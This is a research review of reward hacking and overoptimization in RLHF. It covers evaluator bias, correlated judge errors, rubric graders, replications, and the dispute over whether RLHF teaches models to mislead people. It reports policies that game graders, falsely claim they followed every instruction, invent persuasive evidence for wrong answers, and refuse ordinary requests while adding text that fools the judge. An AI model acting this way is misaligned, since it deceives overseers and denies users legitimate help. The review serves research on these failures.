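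This growth is not reward hacking, because the policy gains no reward from it, but the two are easy to confuse on a plot of length against training steps. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all the popular open-source versions of PPO they examined, so it may have added to length growth in some preference-training runs too. It can't fully explain length growth in preference training, since Singhal and colleagues' reward models scored longer answers higher before any PPO training.

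Two later papers also find that the extra length comes from wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that training on both correct and incorrect responses produces longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. In *R²PO* (2026), GRPO lengthened wrong answers on GSM8K from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212. That test used only 100 questions, and the change is small.

If training makes wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter, the overall trend in length depends on how hard the task is. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that high accuracy during training leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones. The same model, code and type of reward could therefore produce opposite trends on an easy benchmark and a hard one. The paper considers the effect minor under GRPO, where correct and incorrect responses roughly offset each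 other, and more serious under GSPO, a variant that works with the probability of whole responses.

Penalizing length is risky here too, because GRPO scores each response relative to its group. If four answers are all correct and one loses 0.3 points for being long, its reward falls below the group average, and training makes the model less likely to produce it. In a worked example from *DRPO* (2025), a length penalty changes a correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17.

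Output length can also collapse. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes models that learn to answer questions about sound recordings. With ordinary GRPO and a reward for the final answer, responses shrank almost to nothing as the models learned to answer without reasoning. Adding a reward for good reasoning steps made responses grow without limit until the researchers also added a length penalty.

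## How the choice of evaluator changes the result

The same outputs can look like steady progress under one evaluator and reward hacking under another. Suppose each step of optimization lowers the quality of a policy's answers by 0.1 and raises a stylistic feature, such as the amount of bold text, by 0.3. The score falls by 0.1 per step under an evaluator that ignores style, but changes by −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.05 under one that credits style at half weight. After ten steps, the score has fallen by 1 point under the first evaluator and risen by half a point under the second.

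Both judges measure quality perfectly and differ only in the weight they give to style. The verdict reverses once that weight passes one third. The two judges would be indistinguishable on a test set where style hardly varies.

The choice of judge can also change the step at which the score peaks. Suppose instead that step k changes quality by 0.2 − 0.05k, so that quality rises at first and later falls, while style still gains 0.3 per step. The score from the judge that ignores style stops rising at step 4, and the other judge's score stops rising at step 7. A study that ended at step 6 would show overoptimization only with the judge that ignores style.

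A judge's preferences can also create false alarms. If a judge gives the feature a weight of −0.2, the score it assigns falls by 0.06 per step even when quality stays the same.

### How a judge comes to share the proxy's errors

One route is shared preference data, which may be why Eisenstein and colleagues' T5-XXL evaluator showed less reward hacking than PaLM 2 did.

Reward models built from the same base model can also share biases from its pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical preference data and settings. They then scored every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based reward models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and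 the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love".

In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed early and then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. With more than 100,000 comparisons, the gap became much smaller, but reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The experiment used one-word answers, which are very different from essays, but it shows that two reward models built on the same base can share a preference that did not come from the labelers.

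The judge may also be related to the model that wrote the policy's training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how this inflates the policy's scores.

A judge may also lack an answer key, in which case it can only compare an answer with the one it would give itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. A model serving as judge marks these shared mistakes as correct, so it overstates the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. It also understates the accuracy of stronger models.

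The choice of evaluator can reverse a ranking. In an example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. The models' actual accuracies were 41% for the small Qwen and 51% for the Llama.

#### Adding more judges

A panel of judges is a natural remedy, but it helps less than its size suggests. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

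n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ = 0.21 for a panel of ten, made up of five open models with two prompts each, so those ten were worth about 3.5. A panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had ρ = 0.56 and was worth only 1.4 judges, although the three models come from different companies. They made few errors, but tended to make them on the same examples. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a nine-judge panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

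A panel's accuracy depends on more than how independent its judges are. Combining six frontier models with five weaker open ones raised the effective number of judges to 3.8. But on general RewardBench comparisons, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right slightly more often than that of the mixed panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The three frontier models averaged 92% accuracy on the general comparisons but 71% on the safety ones, so a judge validated on general comparisons may be much less reliable on safety.

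Ignoring the errors that judges share also does more damage on some tasks than on others. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 comparisons and tested whether one set of responses was significantly better than another. They ran the test both with every judge's vote counted as a separate observation and with each comparison counted once. On questions about whether an answer stays on topic, 28% of draws showed a significant difference only when every vote was counted separately. The figure was 22% on factual questions and at most 2% on mathematics and precise instructions.

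### Format bias in people, GPT-4 and reward models

Among the errors that evaluators share, a preference for certain formatting is the one researchers can measure most directly. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took responses containing a feature such as bold text and removed only that feature, making 200 pairs for each feature. They then asked GPT-4 and several open reward models to choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge should pick each version about half the time. The table shows how often five of the judges picked the version with the feature.

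| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |

With 200 pairs, the standard error is at most about 3.5 points, so most of these biases are real. All five judges favor bold text, so a policy that learned to use more of it would appear to improve under any of them. But a policy that learned to add emojis and changed nothing else would appear to improve under Skywork-Critic and get worse under FsfairX.

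OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists is stronger.

The evidence on people is less direct because Zhang and colleagues did not show people the controlled pairs. Instead, they compared preferred and rejected responses in about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of preferred responses and 15.8% of rejected ones. These gaps could partly reflect real differences in quality. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's format preferences are usually stronger than people's, and that people do not favor emojis and links as GPT-4 does. That seems plausible, but the comparison is rough because the votes and GPT-4's judgments concern different responses.

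The judge's instructions also matter. GPT-4 also labeled the UltraFeedback dataset, with instructions that listed specific qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Preferred and rejected responses differed less in format there than in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gives a general preference. This could be partly because the two datasets contain different responses, but specific instructions may also reduce the influence of a judge's own preferences.

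#### How little biased data it takes

To see how a reward model acquires such a bias, Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and removed responses that contained bold text or lists. A reward model trained on the remainder chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the rejected one did not. Adding about 100 of these pairs (0.14%) raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% of such pairs raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

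A hundred pairs would barely change the overall share of lists among preferred responses. This may help explain how lists spread in Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness experiment even though the preference data did not favor them. A small subset of pairs that differ mainly in formatting could have taught the bias without noticeably changing the averages.

Policies then exploited these reward models. DPO increased the use of bold text and lists, even with the reward model trained on the filtered data. PPO and a repeated form of DPO, which keep generating new responses for the reward model to score, increased it further.

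Correcting the evaluator's formatting bias also changed the ranking of models that were already trained. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models on AlpacaEval's prompts, first with an ordinary reward model and then with one they had trained to ignore bold text and lists. The ordinary reward model placed Llama 3 8B above a version of GPT-4, and the corrected one placed it below. Another 8-billion-parameter Llama model still outranked GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model, itself built on Llama, favors other Llama models, a bias that their formatting correction would not have removed.

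### Language-model graders as training rewards

For tasks such as medical advice, developers increasingly have a language model grade answers against a checklist, or rubric, and base the reward on that grade. Several recent experiments have checked the results with another grader, and they show that the choice of this additional grader largely determines the conclusion.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the same test answers. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, the score Claude gave the model peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined to an average of 28.2% over the last 200 of the 600 steps. The score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising, to 72%.

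On ResearchQA, a set of science questions, Claude's score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4% over the same final steps. The starting model, training method and pair of graders were the same, so the size of the decline depended on the questions and their rubrics. Removing a random half of the criteria from the reward at each step raised the average over those final steps by 7 points on science and 2 points on medicine.

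Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the second judge cannot explain such a divergence, because it would shift the whole curve by a constant. That is true if the judge is always, say, five points too strict, but a judge that consistently penalizes some feature will deduct more points as the policy uses that feature more, as in the false alarm described earlier. Yang and colleagues concede that errors that change with the policy could produce the same curves, so they also examined the outputs and the criteria on which the two graders disagreed. Both gave evidence of template-like shortcuts, which supports their reading better than the shape of the curves does.

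#### The strength of the grader

A more accurate grader makes this kind of hacking rarer. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and checked both against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the training grader had newly marked as satisfied and measured what share all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, that share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects and did not grow.

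The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. For example, both gave credit when a response met only one part of a two-part criterion. If the panel tends to make these mistakes too, its verdicts understate the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives some reason to think it might, because two quite different kinds of rubric grader in that study disagreed with human raters in largely the same places, even when the researchers used more capable versions.

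#### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also kept the panel fixed and changed its instructions. With the rubric, the three judges preferred the medical model trained with the stronger grader over its starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

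Mahmoud and colleagues read this as reward hacking of a rubric that rarely penalizes errors. The lower factual correctness supports that reading. But the trained model's score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, kept improving until the end of training. The judges without a rubric may also have given brevity more weight than a physician would.

The human data is not yet conclusive. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but only on whether a response met a given criterion. This supports the panel's judgments on single criteria more than its overall preferences. A fairer test would have physicians compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

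#### When the second judge is fooled too

The most worrying case is when a stronger judge approves of the hack. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as a gold judge, trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, and then trained policies against these smaller judges. Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning first eventually overoptimized, while the gold scores of policies trained against judges that reasoned first kept rising.

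One policy in the second group had learned to decline ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The researchers found this in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected, even though the group had avoided reward hacking by the usual standard. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick did not help.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, but it worked better in creative writing, where the policy won 89.6% of comparisons, than on the benchmark's hard prompts, where it won 39.1%. GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, so these results do not show how well the trick would work on another company's judge. A later policy, trained to win direct comparisons, scored highly on both sets of prompts.

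These results appear to contradict those of Raychev and colleagues, whose story-writing policies usually reached higher gold ratings with proxies that answered without reasoning first. The difference may arise because Raychev and colleagues' gold model also answered without reasoning first, while GPT-OSS-120B reasoned before answering. In each experiment, policies scored higher with proxies that worked more like the gold judge. Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning judges lost their advantage unless they had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. A high gold score may therefore partly measure how closely the proxy resembles the gold judge.

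Simpler versions of the trick are easier to stop. In early runs for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a policy learned to claim in its responses that it had followed every instruction, and the grader sometimes accepted the claim. The researchers fine-tuned the grader, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.656, and added two criteria that told it to look for such claims. The paper reports that these changes solved the problem in its experiments.

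*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gives the grader known biases, so the researchers know which behavior counts as exploiting the reward without needing a second judge. The method can show how a policy finds a given bias, but not which biases an ordinary grader has.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts overoptimization

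Full training runs are expensive, so developers often choose a reward model by how accurately it tells good responses from bad ones on a benchmark. However, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the performance of policies trained with the reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

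Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, proposed judging reward model benchmarks by how well they predict overoptimization. They used a number, γ, to measure how severely policies overoptimized against each reward model under best-of-n and PPO. They worked mainly with mathematics, where it is clear which answer people should prefer. Calculating γ requires optimizing against every reward model, which takes too much computation for routine use, so they compared 16 benchmark designs to look for one that would predict γ with less computation.

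In the best designs, the good and bad responses differed in correctness and as little as possible in anything else. Each prompt came with several of each, and the responses came from many different models, because rewriting one model's response in several styles did not provide enough variety.

The scoring rule mattered too. Three good and three bad responses to a prompt form nine good-bad pairs. Under strict accuracy, a reward model gets credit for the prompt only if it ranks all nine pairs correctly, while an alternative measure scores each pair separately. Strict accuracy predicted γ and best-of-n results better than the alternative did, but it was less closely related to PPO results. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on a perfect ranking.

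Kim and colleagues then tested their design on code and safety with nine reward models and best-of-16. On code, it predicted performance better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, higher RM-Bench scores went with clearly worse performance. The new design's scores had a rank correlation above 0.6 with safety performance, but the linear relationship was not significant. The safety test relied on another evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, to decide whether each response was a refusal, and Kim and colleagues attribute part of the noise to its unstable judgments.

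Kim and colleagues warn against treating the correlation with γ as the goal. Across their 16 designs, a closer fit to γ generally meant a closer fit to PPO results, but this relationship weakened above a correlation of about 0.9. The value of γ depends on the training algorithm and its settings, so a benchmark tuned to match it perfectly may work only for that algorithm and those settings. The warning makes sense, although 16 designs are too few to show exactly where the relationship weakens.

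#### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning give different answers

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, ran the larger test. Their benchmark covers six domains, and in most of them a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with average performance on those benchmarks.

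The relationship varied by domain. Accuracy on factual questions was the best overall predictor, and accuracy on mathematics was an especially good predictor for mathematics and code. Staying on topic and treating equally good answers equally were less informative domains. None of the seven benchmarks directly tests those skills, so a weak correlation does not mean they are unimportant.

With PPO, the benchmark was far less useful. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the top-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they came from a different line of models than the policy did. Performance also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts.

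These results do not measure resistance to overoptimization. Best-of-16 is light optimization, and many curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments were still rising at that point. For PPO, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed would look the same as one that stayed at its peak.

The results also suggest that a reward model works best when it is closely related to the policy, and that an evaluator is more informative when it is unrelated to the reward model.

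### Which judge suits which task

An answer key is the strongest evaluator for mathematics and short factual questions because a policy can't raise its score through formatting or persuasion. It suits experiments about correct answers better than experiments about good explanations. Program tests have the same advantage for code as long as the policy cannot see or change them.

For most other tasks, the evaluator can be a trained reward model, a prompted language model or a person. The first two have different strengths. The table shows the accuracy of a leading example of each on *RewardBench 2*.

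| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89.8% | 77.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 75.5% | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 61.9% | 66.3% |
| Safety | 88.1% | 96.7% |
| Staying on topic | 80.5% | 98.4% |

The prompted model was much better at mathematics, perhaps because it could solve the problems itself, and the small reward model was better at everything else shown. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would score differently. The factual accuracy labels required two prompted language models to agree, so that row partly measures agreement with those models. The labels for precise instructions are more trustworthy because programs checked whether the responses followed them.

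A larger reward model remains the practical choice for tracing a whole overoptimization curve, and its scores are most convincing when it differs from the proxy in both pretraining and preference data. A prompted model is easier to make independent of the preference data, and researchers can change the question they ask it. Running it both with and without a rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, takes little extra work and can reveal a disagreement that researchers would miss with one set of instructions. On open-ended chat, where formatting varies most, researchers need to check either kind of judge for format bias, and length-controlled win rates correct only for length.

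Human evaluators are most authoritative when the goal is to satisfy people. If readers of a chat reply find lists easier to use, the evaluation should count their preference for lists rather than treat it as an error. On a medical question, the same preference should count for much less than whether the dose is right. People who read many outputs also notice things that automatic judges miss, such as the misleading refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

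Untrained human judges can be less reliable than automated evaluators on tasks that require checking. A program could detect in a second the broken links that misled Anthropic's crowdworkers. People judging long passages or code under a time limit face a harder version of the same problem. Even careful human labels are imperfect. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, both kinds of grader disagreed with the human raters in the same places, and the results did not show whether the graders shared a flaw or the raters had followed unwritten conventions.

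## Replications of RLHF studies

An RLHF experiment involves dozens of small decisions that a paper may not mention, such as where to cut a prompt that is too long. Any of them can change the result, even when the task, the reward and the evaluator stay the same. Replications can reveal which decisions matter, but researchers use "replication" for three kinds of study that provide different evidence.

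Re-running the original code shows whether it produces the published curve and how much that curve varies by chance. It can't expose a mistake in the set-up, because the second run repeats the mistake. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs of a coding agent, whose scores differed by about 1.6 points on benchmarks close to the training tasks and 2.0 points on others. Scores on single benchmarks with only 50 to 127 tasks varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points, mostly because so few tasks make a noisy test. A five-point gain from that pipeline is therefore probably real, but a two-point gain may be chance.

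Rebuilding an experiment from its published description shows whether the description contains everything needed to reproduce the result. New code is unlikely to repeat bugs in the original, so a matching result is stronger evidence than one from rerunning the original code. A failed replication is harder to interpret, since either team may have made a mistake.

Testing a claim on a new task or with a new method shows how far it extends. If the result doesn't recur, the cause may be the task or anything else that changed. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles this way by moving from simulated labels to human ones. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) changes the method instead, replacing the large reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensemble experiment with small decision-tree models that read a numerical summary of each response. These need so little compute that ordinary processors can test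 more than 12,000 configurations in a day. Ensembles helped again, and the gain came from conservative scoring. That agrees with Coste and colleagues but not with Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that a plain average did at least as well on human data.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarization pipeline

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) repeated Stiennon and colleagues' TL;DR experiment with open models. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size and a single learning rate for every stage. They used GPT-3.5 instead of human labelers to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

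The main trends recurred. Larger reward models ranked held-out pairs more accurately, with accuracy rising from 62.8% at the smallest size to 68.9% at the largest. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from larger policies more often, and it chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

The original paper did not give enough detail to rebuild the experiment. Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details, many of which they took from OpenAI's code or inferred from the behaviour of a model OpenAI had released. The paper's formula for the reward model's initial weights lacks a square root that the code includes. Relying on the code made the rebuild more faithful but less independent, since a mistake in OpenAI's code could have carried over.

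#### Details that change the reward

A reward model produces a number after every token, but training adjusts only the number at the end-of-text token. The other numbers are meaningless and almost always negative. In one sample summary, the number after an early word was −7.04 and the final score was 0.65. If a policy reaches its length limit before producing the end-of-text token, code that reads the last number returns a meaningless score.

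Huang and colleagues gave every unfinished summary a fixed score of −1, as they suspect OpenAI did. This rule normally discourages rambling, but its effect depends on the reward model's scale. The largest reward model gave one summary by their smallest SFT model a score of −3.4. On that scale, a policy could have increased its reward by never finishing a summary. The trained policies did learn to finish, but the rule might work differently with another reward model.

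Padding can cause a similar problem. Many programs use the end-of-text token to pad short texts to a common length. The training code then ignores all padding, including the token that marks the real ending, so the model never learns to stop. Anyone who looked only at output length might mistake this for a policy exploiting a reward model's preference for long answers.

An optional step called reward whitening divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. With this step, policies wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often. Summaries of similar length did about equally well with and without whitening, so the step seems to have lowered the win rate mainly by shortening the text. Some other details barely matter. For example, moving the padding from the right of the text to the left changed the largest reward model's average score by about 0.0005.

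Truncation limits the information available to the policy. The pipeline allows 512 tokens for a Reddit post and its title. When the text is too long, the pipeline removes whole paragraphs from the end until it fits. In the paper's example, a 519-token post shrinks to 449 tokens and loses the end of the story, so the policy can only omit the ending or invent one. Reddit posts usually lose little text, but much longer documents in other tasks can lose nearly all of it.

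#### High reward and poor summaries

Two of the runs with 1-billion-parameter models achieved a high reward, yet GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Their KL divergences were about 50 and 85 nats. At 0.05 per nat, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their reward, but the reward model's scores rose by more than that. Some of the summaries were one long string of words without spaces.

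A weak reward model is the most likely cause. The smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance, while the two larger sizes agreed on 73% and 77%. A check on held-out human labels could easily have missed the problem, because the smallest reward models' accuracy was 51% on one batch of labels and 77% on another.

The seed also mattered, because only two of the four runs at this size failed so badly. With the same code, data and settings, a team that trained one policy could have reported either a success or a clear case of overoptimization. Stiennon and colleagues produced overoptimized summaries deliberately by weakening the KL penalty, whereas here they appeared in ordinary runs. GPT-3.5 was the only judge of the finished policies, so this replication doesn't show how people would have rated the summaries.

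### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that standard RLHF makes models better at convincing people that their answers are right without making the answers right more often.

The experiments used QuALITY and APPS. On QuALITY, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. One reward model was trained on human judgements of such arguments, and another on general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena.

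A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model wrote Python programs for APPS problems and earned a reward when a program passed the problem's two easiest tests. The reward was meant to imitate a hurried reviewer. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

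People judged answers from the models before and after RLHF with PPO, on 250 questions per task. They had three minutes to judge a QuALITY answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. Correct judgements earned them more money. The false positive rate in the table is the share of outputs that people accepted as correct on questions that both models got wrong.

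| Task and reward | Change in human approval | False positive rate | Share of human judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The judges' false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model on QuALITY and by 18.3 points on APPS, while correctness barely improved. The trained QuALITY model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people thought of. The judges used the full three minutes on QuALITY and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

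Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which the reward was true correctness, and there correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that their PPO code worked and that the imperfect rewards caused the problem. They contrast their work with studies that deliberately train models to deceive, and attribute their result to "standard, innocuous practices".

#### What the code showed

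In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) began by re-running the published code, intending to build on it. They used QuALITY with the general reward model and reproduced the original training curve, in which the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly.

They also noticed that the trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers. Even before PPO, the published SFT model answered B 88.5% of the time. This odd pattern led them to read the code closely.

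The code gave the policy only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that about 86 to 88% did not. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story.

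They then changed several things at once. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy would reason before choosing an answer, rather than answer first as in the original. Accuracy rose above 70% along with the reward. The write-up gives the starting accuracy as 49% in one place and 36% in another. Guessing would give 50%, so the 36% figure probably counts unfinished answers as wrong, and part of the rise from 36% may come from the policy learning to finish its answers.

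To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages again and hid the story from the reward model.

| Model and prompts | Story seen by the policy | Story seen by the reward model | Accuracy after PPO | Reward up and accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with Llama 2 | Opening only | None | About 50% | Yes |
| New, with Llama 3.1 | Opening only | None | Close to chance | No |
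| New, with Llama 3.1 | All | All | Above 70% | No |

#### What the ablation leaves open

With the new model and prompts, restoring the full story raised accuracy from near chance to above 70%, so the missing text largely explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly. It does not explain why the hacking disappeared, because that happened while the passages were still short. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the hacking entirely to the missing information, but their own ablation contradicts this.

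Either the new model or the new prompts could have removed the hacking, and the replicators did not test the two separately. They argue that the original result looks fragile either way, since it would depend on an older model or on a particular way of asking for the answer. That seems right, but it is a different criticism from the one about missing text. Nobody has tried the original model and prompts with the full story. An average passage would not fit into Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens, so that test would need shorter passages.

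The conclusion also depends on how hacking is defined. Chandna and colleagues looked for reward rising while accuracy fell, whereas the original paper mainly found that people approved of more answers while accuracy stayed about the same. A policy that remained at chance but argued more persuasively would not count as hacking in the re-examination, yet it could still mislead people. Only a new human study could rule this out, and the re-examination did not include one.

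It also did not test the task-specific reward model, though that model had been trained without the story too. Each run took about three days on eight high-end GPUs, and the write-up describes no repeats with different seeds. Results from the smallest TL;DR models show why repeats would be useful.

On APPS, Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem but did not retrain a model. The code cut off about 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect on this task. The control with true correctness somewhat supports this view. People became better calibrated in that run, so if it used the same limits, truncation alone did not make them worse at judging programs. The APPS result is therefore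 better supported than the QuALITY result.

#### The original team's reply

The LessWrong version of the re-examination includes a reply from the original team, who defend both the design and the conclusion.

They say the reward models were flawed by design, because the experiment studied what happens when supervision is flawed. They call the deception of human judges unintended because nobody prompted the model to deceive people, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that an exploitable reward does not by itself make the resulting behaviour intentional, since otherwise all training on human preferences would count as deliberately eliciting misbehaviour. They also point out that the reward model's flaws differ considerably from those of real people, so the tricks that worked on human judges could easily have failed.

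They say that a reward model without the article imitates realistic supervision, because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. Earlier research on overseeing AI systems also used judges who could not read the whole QuALITY passage. They add that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power that leading laboratories have for long inputs. They accept that intentionality is a matter of degree, and think it is worth studying how details such as truncation affect whether people are deceived.

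#### A bug or a model of human oversight

There are fairly good reasons to hide the story from the reward model. The human judges had only three minutes, and reading 5,000 tokens takes around 15 at an ordinary pace. Real reviewers also often approve work they have only skimmed. But a person can look up a suspicious quotation in seconds, while a reward model without the story can't detect even a completely invented one. The judges in the earlier studies also had help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine or an opponent who argued for the other answer. Without the story or such help, the reward model was a weaker judge than the human judges it stood in for.

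Hiding most of the story from the policy is much harder to defend. The usual worry about human oversight is that a model will have information its judge lacks and use it to mislead the judge. Here the policy usually lacked the information to answer correctly, so its best way to raise the reward was to argue persuasively for a guess. Small companies may well truncate their inputs, but a developer who noticed that this made most questions unanswerable would surely fix it.

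Accuracy on QuALITY rose in the control run with true correctness as the reward, which complicates this criticism. If the policy was still reading shortened passages, it must have found some clues to the right answer, perhaps in the wording of the options. In that case, the policy could have learned to use those clues, but training with the learned reward models did not teach it to.

Chandna and colleagues also say that the paper never mentions the missing information. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. Readers therefore could not have worked out the set-up from the table. The reply calls the experiment a model organism, meaning a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. Building one is reasonable, but the paper presented its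 pipeline as standard.

The QuALITY experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to people when the reward model can't check the facts and the policy often can't find them. A better test of the broader claim would give the policy the whole story and hide it only from the reward model.

### The claim on other tasks

Mathematics allows a similar test in which the judge sees the full question and the solution but not the answer key, so it must rely on its own ability.

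Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy on competition-style problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's reward kept rising and its verdicts became less closely related to the truth. This capable policy learned to convince its judge of wrong answers even though its inputs were complete, so the pattern does not require truncation. Unlike the QuALITY policy, this one first became considerably better at the task.

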